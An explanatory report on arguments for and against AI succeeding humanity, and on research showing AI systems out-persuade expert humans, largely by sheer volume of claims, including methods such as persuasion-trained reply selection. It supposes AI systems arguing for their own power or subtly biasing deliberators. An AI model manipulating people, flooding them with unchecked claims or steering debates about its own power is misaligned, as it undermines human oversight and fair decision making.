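# Persuasive Asymmetry Between AI Systems and Humans in Deciding Whether AI Should Succeed Humanity

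## AI succession and the deliberation it would need

AI succession means AI systems taking over from humanity as the main holders of power over the future, whether or not humans survive the change. Successionism is the view that this would be good, or at least acceptable. The idea predates today's AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), expected machines to match human reasoning by about 2040 and thought humanity might then have produced "a worthy successor". The phrase now has a following among people who build AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

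A decision to hand the future over to AI systems would bind everyone, including people not yet born, and might be impossible to reverse. So one common answer to successionists is that humanity should first deliberate at length and on fair terms. Deliberation here means a group's exchange of reasons before it makes a decision that binds all its members. A deliberator is a human whose considered judgement that exchange should form. But AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, and people also use them to draft, summarise and frame the material they deliberate with. This would be a problem for any large public decision, and especially for one about how much power AI systems should have.

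### What succession could look like

The starkest form of succession is replacement, in which humans die out and AI systems inherit what they leave. This could happen without violence. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), describes a "gradual petering out" in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. He rules out forcing the change on living people, and he would be content for a few small human communities to continue for the sake of diversity.

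In a gradual handover, humans stay alive while decisions pass bit by bit to AI systems. The philosopher William MacAskill raised the possibility of something like this in a 2018 interview, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He suggested that decision making might move "more and more from human agents to artificial agents", perhaps over a very long time. MacAskill had a deliberate process in mind, but a handover could also happen without anyone choosing it, if enough firms and ministries each delegate a little more every year. There would then be no obvious moment at which to hold the deliberation.

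Under shared power, humans and AI systems both keep a real say. This becomes succession once AI systems hold most of the power, and a society could cross that line without noticing. It is also the least detailed version. MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

Actual proposals don't always fit one of these categories. In Moravec's picture of the coming century, robot companies do all the work on Earth, while humans live off taxes on those companies and keep the vote, which they deny to even very superior machines. Beyond Earth, former companies, and former humans who have given up their legal standing as people, grow into superintelligences without limit. This is hard to describe as anything but succession, even though humans on Earth can still vote.

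### Why some people want it, and why others would wait

In his best-known image, Moravec describes AIs as "mind children" who inherit from humanity as ordinary children inherit from their parents. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) develops this image by comparing AIs to space settlers. Some of our descendants may spread through physical space and others through the space of possible minds, and on this view evolution gives us no reason to be hostile to one kind in advance.

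The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues mainly that succession will happen anyway. In *Richard Sutton*, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no body gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world; researchers will work out how intelligence functions; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. None of these steps shows that the result would be good, and Sutton grants that it could be bad. He welcomes succession for a separate reason: he sees the move from beings that replicate to beings that others design as a great transition in the universe, and he thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He also wants the change to be voluntary.

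Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, said in a talk reported by Vox that consciousness, the capacity for experience, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as only the torch that currently carries this flame, and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further, into forms of value that humans can't imagine.

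Shiller's argument is the most explicit of the four. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that we can fairly easily avoid passing on our vices. He also holds that if a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we ought to make it, even when the choice changes who those later people are. Because the land and energy that support human lives could support better artificial lives, he concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be to let ourselves be replaced. He considers improving humans instead, but thinks starting from scratch will probably be easier. Shiller acknowledges that a sceptic may treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

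The case for caution rests on the worries that succession couldn't be undone and that we don't know what the successors would be like, and each makes the other worse. Humanity can't reconsider if it is extinct, and if it has handed power to more capable systems, it can reconsider only if they let it. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind, and if we wrongly believed we had, the flame in Faggella's image would go out. Even if the successors were conscious, their values might be bad. Patel made this point to Sutton by pointing out that Nazis were human too, so kinship alone is no reason to feel comfortable about who takes over. *Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, notes that sensible utilitarians already attach caveats about how hard it is to define value correctly or to check that an AI is pursuing it.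 The essay's own objection is a preference for one's own kind, which no evidence about the successors would remove.

The worries about irreversibility and doubt show that a generation as unsure as ours would be unwise to commit to succession, but not that succession would be wrong. A successionist could agree that committing now would be unwise without giving up the goal.

### The long reflection

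The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, would work out its values before taking irreversible steps.

Ord thinks humanity should bring existential risks very low before the reflection begins. *The Precipice*, his book on these risks, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with one in ten from AI alone, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He does not think humanity has to finish reflecting before doing anything at all. In passages that MichaelA quotes, he asks for enough confidence "in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold and potentially irreversible action, and he expects ordinary life and progress to go on meanwhile, much as they did through the Renaissance.

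Ord's guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, meaning to keep options open. He applies it to a case very close to Shiller's, in which humanity deliberately causes its own extinction. That choice would close off nearly all other options, so Ord suggests delaying our ability to make it or requiring a large supermajority. Either would still leave room for the unlikely possibility that humanity comes to see its extinction as for the best.

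Proposed lengths for the long reflection vary widely. *Long reflection*, an online reference entry, lists figures from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, which he compares to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is a thousandth of one per cent of a billion-year future. In a more recent essay from the research group Forethought, he treats the long reflection as only one candidate for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which humanity could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is.

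Ord and MacAskill leave nearly all of the substantive question open, so nearly everything depends on how well the deliberation goes. Arden Koehler, interviewing Ord, asked whether a worldwide conversation about the future would just look like politics, with all its tribalism. Ord agreed that current political discourse falls far short. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not one that merely stops today's factions from fighting.

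MacAskill asks even more of the process. He hopes that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and says that a failure to converge would make him more suspicious that there is. Convergence is only good evidence if people get there by weighing reasons for themselves, though. Suppose most of them took advice from the same few AI systems, and those systems leaned slightly one way. They might well converge whether or not the answer was right, and extra centuries wouldn't necessarily help, since the lean would be at work the whole time. (This is an inference from MacAskill's argument, not something he says.)

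A long reflection may well never happen. Lukas Gloor, a researcher MichaelA also quotes, thinks a long and careful reflection is not the most likely outcome. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return without anyone having chosen the result after reflection. MichaelA concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how to stop someone from acting alone in the meantime. If humanity decides about succession in years instead of centuries, a distorted debate is more dangerous because there is less time to notice the distortion.

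### Persuasion, manipulation and asymmetry

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Deliberation without persuasion would be pointless, since nobody would change their mind on hearing a better argument.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. An AI system that convinces a deliberator to support succession by laying out Shiller's argument is only persuading her. It would deceive her if it claimed that scientists have settled whether AI systems are conscious. If it worked out that she is lonely and offered friendship in return for agreement, it would bypass her judgement, even if everything it said were true.

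A persuasive asymmetry is a lasting difference in how far each of two parties can sway the other, or an audience, by communication. One lost debate doesn't establish it. It doesn't imply manipulation either, because a speaker can have a large and lasting advantage just by arguing well and knowing more. But even without manipulation, listeners hear one side's reasons at full strength and the other side's at less, so the better advocate may win on a question where it has the worse case.

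### Three places for an AI in the debate

Who benefits from a persuasive asymmetry depends on the AI's role in the deliberation. The AI could be a party to it, arguing that AI systems ought to have more power or standing. Sutton's views point towards giving it this role. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and a being that shouldn't be a slave can presumably argue its own case. The asymmetry between AI systems and humans would then favour the side that would gain from succession. Listeners could see the conflict of interest and make some allowance for it, but it isn't clear how much they should make when each argument looks sound on its own. If the humans brought in an AI advocate to even things up, they would have to trust it to argue against its own kind.

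Human factions for or against succession can also use AI to persuade people. The asymmetry is then between groups of people, and it depends on who has the stronger model, the larger budget and the better information about the audience. Vox describes wealthy technologists with links to the Trump administration among the successionists. Giving every faction an equally good system might cancel the advantage of one over another, but the deliberators would then face several very persuasive systems instead of one. Moravec expected companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". A political faction could use the same tools.

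The remaining role, which MacAskill recommends, is that of an adviser or mediator that claims to be neutral. He thinks it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell very capable AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps devise new moral experiences for people to learn from, while humans still make the judgements.

Having AI advise while humans decide is attractive, but the persuasive asymmetry is hardest to see when AI is an adviser. People consult advisers in order to be influenced, and no opponent is present to object. An adviser also shapes opinion without arguing for anything, through the options it lists and what it leaves out of a summary. On succession, an AI adviser's neutrality is open to question because it is itself an AI and the company that trained it may also have a stake. The AI need not intend any of this.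 A slight bias left over from training would push everyone who consulted the same system in the same direction, whereas the errors of many human advisers would at least partly cancel out.

One underlying model could fill all these roles at once, arguing for a campaign in one conversation and summarising the debate impartially in another.

### Putting a number on it

Researchers measure a speaker's persuasiveness indirectly through its persuasive effect, which is the shift in average agreement with a statement compared with a control group, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

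In an invented example, two thousand people rate the statement "Humanity should one day let AI systems make its most important decisions", and their average agreement is 22. Researchers split them at random into two equal groups. The first group talks with an AI that argues for the statement, while the control group talks with the same AI about gardening. Everyone then rates the statement again. The average is now 33 in the first group and 24 in the control group.

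The group the AI talked to rose 11 points to 33, and the control group rose 2 points to 24, so the AI's persuasive effect is 9 points. The control group's rise would have happened without persuasion, perhaps because people warm to an idea when they think about it a second time. If a skilled human campaigner talks to a third group and it ends up at 28, the campaigner's effect is 4 points and the AI's lead is 5. That lead would need to appear again on other topics and with other campaigners before it could be called an asymmetry.

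An average effect of nine points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten went from firm rejection to near-total agreement while the rest didn't move. With an average of 33, most of these people may still be against succession. An honest argument and a clever lie can both produce a nine-point effect, so a researcher can't tell from the figure alone whether anyone was manipulated.

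## Contests between AI systems and skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems would out-persuade several kinds of skilled human across ten topics, since a lead over one opponent on one topic could be luck. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, fixing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, supported the work.

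### Four groups of human opponents

In the first three experiments, the researchers recruited listeners through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and asked each one to rate a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. The listener then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a persuader who argued for that position, and afterward rated the position again. The persuader was a human or an AI, chosen at random, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by giving information, which had worked best in earlier research.

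On the human side were ordinary Prolific users, people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The researchers gave the experts a lot of help. Debaters practised for about an hour and a half with real listeners beforehand. Canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. Expert persuaders also competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI still led every group:

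| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected users | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Human canvassers moved participants 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, which is a large effect for 15 minutes of typing. The AI's effect was nearly twice as large.

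Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders in the same group differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and no individual human did better than the AI. At least in this format, a side in a debate couldn't expect to close the gap by finding an exceptional speaker. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

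Many listeners changed sides, which an average shift alone does not show. The AI converted 48% of those who started out opposed to the position, while the human groups converted between 24% and 34%. Suppose that 70 of 100 deliberators start out against a proposal and that each talks with one persuader who favours it. At the AI's rate, about 34 of the 70 would switch, giving the proposal 64 supporters. At the human rates, 17 to 24 would switch, giving it 47 to 54. The difference could decide a simple majority vote, but even the AI's rate would fall short of two thirds. The example assumes that the 30 original supporters do not change their minds and that nobody argues the other side. It also applies rates measured on UK policy questions to a proposal that could be on any topic.

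### Getting people to part with money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the researchers added a fourth experiment that measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

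Listeners who had talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving, including emotional appeal and getting people to plan how they would act. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that someone who has just been persuaded may rate everything about the conversation highly, so we can't tell from these ratings which tactics worked.

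Two features of the experiment limit the result. Fundraisers usually speak to people, often face to face, and the experiment allowed neither. Participants had also received the £1 only minutes earlier, so it was easy to give away. The AI's advantage clearly extends beyond survey answers, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether people would give up something they had long held and valued, which is closer to what accepting AI succession would require of them.

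### Volume as the source of the lead

The obvious response to losing is to train. In the second experiment, 43 debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. (Coaching may have helped more than the drop from 4.6 suggests. The 4.6 figure pools the AI's results across experiments. Compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0.)

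In the same experiment, the researchers held some AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, so that their messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, putting it level with the coached debaters. Because the limit changed speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

It is easy to underestimate how much the limit took away. An unrestricted AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. A debater's averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. At that pace, a debater would need

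294 ÷ 54 × 95 ≈ 517 seconds,

or about eight and a half minutes, to match one AI reply. Some of the 95 seconds went on reading the listener's last message, and that part wouldn't grow with a longer answer. But even if reading took 20 seconds, the debater would need about seven minutes. A typical conversation had six turns, so matching the AI throughout would take somewhere between 43 and 52 minutes, in conversations that typically lasted 14. Coaching didn't help with this at all. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages (59 words) but took longer over them (110 seconds), so they produced words a little more slowly than before.

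More words leave room for more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract every fact-checkable claim and check it by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds, while the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation (claim density) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), and it predicted the effect equally well among the human groups alone. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between human and AI persuaders.

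The fitted relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with roughly the same gain in persuasion. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so if the loss of claims explains the whole 4.2-point drop, each halving lowers persuasion by about 2.6 points. On that assumption, an AI would have to make 74 claims in one conversation to add another 2.6 points to its present lead. People would struggle to read that many in a quarter of an hour, so if making more claims were the only way to persuade more, the AI's lead might not grow much further in this format. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and future models may find other ways to persuade.

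The correlation is based on only thirteen groups, and none of these experiments varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The closest thing to a direct test is the comparison between the slowed AI and the unrestricted one. Listeners rated the slowed AI's arguments about 11.8 points weaker and felt they had learned less by the same margin, while their sense of being understood fell by only 6.8 points. We would expect this pattern if the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information, so that explanation looks likely but is not established.

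Truth seems to matter less than quantity. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. Listeners also barely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The automated checker presumably made errors, which would weaken these correlations, so listeners may be a bit better at spotting falsehoods than 0.05 implies. But with a new claim arriving every 23 seconds, they are unlikely to be good at it.

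Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive, and the reason matters a lot for a deliberation. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that persuades a given listener. In either case people are responding to reasons, even if some are false. But listeners might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Then the AI would be winning partly by bypassing their judgement, and an advocate who stopped to check each claim would be at a disadvantage.

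The mechanism may also work differently on succession. Debates about UK policy can draw on many statistics, but the arguments for and against succession depend largely on consciousness and value, where there is little to fact-check. An AI might therefore have less material to use. Or it might produce philosophical considerations as quickly as it produces statistics, and listeners would find those even harder to check. Results from ten UK policy positions can't show which would happen.

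### What was left after ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their listeners in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. They didn't preregister this follow-up, so it deserves a little less trust than the main results. In the donation experiment, they found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation about four and a half months later.

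How much this fading matters for a decision on succession depends on when people vote. If they vote on the last day of a meeting, the relevant measurement is the one taken straight after the conversation, because the fading comes too late to affect the result. If they vote a year later, most of the effect of any single conversation will have gone, and so will the human persuaders' effect. But a year of deliberation would contain many conversations, and these experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect. Because some of the effect lasted for months, it is less likely that listeners were simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

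All the listeners were paid volunteers, and all the persuaders were strangers to them. People who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently, although the AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor. Politicians and experienced negotiators might also do better than the debaters and canvassers did.

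The conversations also took place entirely in text, under rules that favored the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared paragraphs, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers needed the ban on pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a human advocate in a real deliberation could bring good answers to the objections they expected, and so respond to those in much less than the seven or eight minutes that each human reply took. The effect of speech is less clear. A human speaker in a room has a reputation and a body, and the AI would have to slow its large output of text to the speed of speech. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which political videos persuaded people only slightly better than the same messages in writing.

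### Why earlier comparisons ended in a tie

A year earlier, the combined research showed no clear advantage for either side. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven studies found up to May 2025 that directly compared AI and human persuaders and met its strict criteria. Together they had 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. To combine studies that used different scales, the meta-analysis expressed each lead as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. The pooled lead for AI was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

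Suppose, for illustration, that people's attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale. The AI's leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points in the newer results would then come to a g of about 0.18 to 0.33, well outside the meta-analysis's interval.

The models used in the earlier studies are a more plausible explanation for the difference. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used anything newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human opponents can't explain it, because the earlier studies mostly pitted AI against weaker humans, as Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *This House Debates AI*, and that should have made the AI look better.

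The format probably matters as much. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single fixed message, and in five of those seven the messages were under 200 words. Replying in under a second doesn't help an AI when there is no conversation, and it can't make many claims in a short text. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used the same format in a 2024 experiment with 25,982 American adults, in which 24 models and human researchers each wrote messages of 150 to 250 words. According to Bocconi University, even small models already match humans at this kind of task. The slowed-down AI also lost its lead once its messages were about as short as the humans'.

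Hölbling and colleagues tested for an effect of format but had too little data to show whether it has one. When tested alone, format made no significant difference. In a model that also included the topic and the AI system, single messages did much worse than conversations. But that model fits five coefficients and an intercept to 12 data points, and it also implies that the GPT-3 family is more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence because it compared restricted and unrestricted AI persuaders directly.

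A rerun of the meta-analysis gives AI a small lead. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that searches the literature, extracts the numbers and pools them. On nearly the same question, the system estimated g = 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226. The team, which includes two researchers from the original meta-analysis, describes the two estimates as broadly similar because they differ by less than a conventional tolerance of 0.20. That seems too generous, since the original estimate of 0.02 amounts to a tie while 0.143 is a modest lead, and the two intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093. The rerun also missed two of the seven original studies and wrongly included one that measured which messages people liked instead of which ones changed their minds.

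The study closest to an organised debate also ended in a tie. Belluzzo and colleagues set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Judges scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

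Llama 3.1 is much older than the models that beat the canvassers, so this tie may not last. The formats also differ. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each listener heard one persuader and no opposing speaker, whereas the audience of an Oxford-style debate hears both sides. An opponent can point out false claims, which listeners seem to be poor at noticing for themselves. So a five-point lead in separate conversations doesn't imply the same lead when an AI and a human debate each other. The lead could shrink because the human rebuts the AI's claims, or grow because the human can rebut only a few of the 37. A test with current models and a shared audience would help show which.

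The results showing ties and those showing AI leads are compatible. Given equal length and time, AI systems seem to persuade about as well as very good humans. Their current lead comes from how much material they can give a listener in a few minutes.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Some researchers accept all of this but doubt that it will matter much. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get people's attention and change views they already hold. Campaigners mostly can't pay people to talk to a chatbot, as experimenters do. Simon cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because reaching people is expensive whether an AI or a human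 does the persuading.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, points out that a message's total effect depends on both how many people see it and how far it moves each of them. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that moves people 13 points but reaches one voter in a hundred would shift the national average by 0.13 points, while an advertisement that moves people half a point but reaches half the country would shift it by 0.25.

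Evidence from election campaigns supports the sceptics. *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer essay by Simon and Sacha Altay, cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and turnout barely changed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to AI. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, so lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

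This argument is good for elections but much weaker for an organised deliberation, where the organisers supply the attention. A citizens' assembly pays members of the public, chosen by lot, to spend several weekends reading, listening and talking about one question. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their typical 14-minute text exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, but an assembly would easily reproduce it many times over. Broockman and Kalla also found, in field experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, that long doorstep conversations can durably shift political attitudes. The zero effect from the election studies no longer applies when someone gives a canvasser their full attention.

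Parts of the objection do carry over to an assembly. Members arrive with existing commitments, and *Don't Panic Yet* stresses that party loyalty, often formed early in life, filters what voters take in. It isn't obvious how much this would protect people deliberating on succession. Parties have no settled positions on it that voters grew up with, so party loyalty gives them little guidance, although religious belief or attachment to humanity might filter arguments in the same way. Attention is also limited, because members have a fixed number of hours. An AI that writes 294 words where a human writes 54 can take up a larger share of those hours unless someone limits its output.

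An assembly's recommendation on a question as important as succession would probably need approval from people who hadn't attended, perhaps in a referendum, and Simon's attention bottleneck would apply again to those voters. In a long reflection of the kind MacAskill imagines, most people would presumably spend most of their time thinking about other things, so campaigners for or against succession would find it as hard to reach them as campaigners do now. An AI adviser would have less difficulty, because people come to it with their own questions and are already paying attention.

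## Tailoring arguments to the listener

The AI's lead over human persuaders seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a few minutes. A persuader could also gain from tailoring, which means fitting an argument to what the persuader knows about the individual listener. An AI could get that knowledge in several ways.

An AI trying to persuade a retired nurse at an assembly on AI succession might have only her demographic data, such as her age, education and party, and guess from these that she will care more about future generations than about spreading intelligence through the galaxy. Political campaigns call this microtargeting. Or the AI might have her stated opinion. If she rated succession 15 out of 100 and wrote that she doubts a machine can feel anything, it can address consciousness without having to guess. It can also learn from the conversation. If she dismisses the argument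 about consciousness but mentions her grandchildren, the AI can talk about them instead.

Experiments that compare a "personalised" chatbot with a "non-personalised" one usually measure only the value of knowing something about the listener in advance. Researchers can choose whether to give an AI demographic data and stated opinions, but they can't withhold what the listener says during the conversation, so both chatbots can usually adapt to the listener's replies.

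### Six facts about an opponent

In the experiment that did most to suggest that tailoring works, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 people in the United States with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute written debate. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to defend. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

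Compared with debating a human who had no personal data, debating a GPT-4 that had the six facts raised the odds of ending up in closer agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues also express the main result as 64.4%, which is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds, or that GPT-4 won 64.4% of its debates. It restates the odds. An increase of 81.2% multiplies the odds by 1.812, and

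1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644.

When people who debated the personalised GPT-4 were paired with people who debated a human, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of pairs, excluding ties. If the two were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. Ties are probably common on a five-point scale. If, for illustration, 40 of every 100 pairs were tied, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21.

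*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error in the original article, which had reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). The corrected gain in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07), and Salvi and colleagues accept that the comparison can't establish that personal data helped. They still hold that GPT-4 used the data more effectively than humans did. The evidence for this looks very thin, since the results for humans are also compatible with a modest gain, and the humans had to read and use the facts while being timed. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed human debaters still holds after the correction.

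Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in style between the messages GPT-4 wrote with and without personal data about its opponents. They suspect that it used the data to choose which issues to raise with each person. They had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and choosing the right point matters a lot when there is room for so few. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation may include the right one without tailoring. If so, tailoring should matter less when the AI can write as much as it likes.

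### Stronger levers than personal data

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring on nearly 77,000 UK adults, with 19 models and 707 political issues. In one experiment, they gave the AI the listener's initial rating and written explanation of it. In later experiments, they also trained models on this material and nine more facts about the listener, such as age, party and trust in AI, or had a separate model use all of this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that listener.

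Averaged over all these methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average condition in the study had a persuasive effect of 9.4 points, so knowing about the listener in advance contributed less than a twentieth of that. Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Added persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
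| Giving the AI personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The persuasion training in the table used a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone. At each turn, this model chose from at least a dozen candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The method raised one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A faction in a debate about succession might therefore not need a big budget to get a strong persuader. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, which their developers had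 already trained heavily.

Persuasion training and the instruction to use facts both lowered accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Persuasion training lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. In the conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as likely to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, or roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or roughly 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation.

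The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that an AI under pressure to supply more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. It might run out sooner on succession, where there is little to fact-check. An adviser chosen for being convincing could then mislead deliberators a lot without anyone intending it.

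### Why knowing the listener adds so little

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or school teaching. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their answers to questions on topics such as age, religion, income and party. Persuasive messages moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored ones did not do clearly better. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points, and the two studies' results are therefore consistent.

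Argyle and colleagues then had another model reduce each message to one sentence giving its core argument. GPT-4's tailored and generic messages differed in wording, but their core arguments overlapped heavily. Perhaps there are only a few good arguments on a familiar political issue, and they work on most people.

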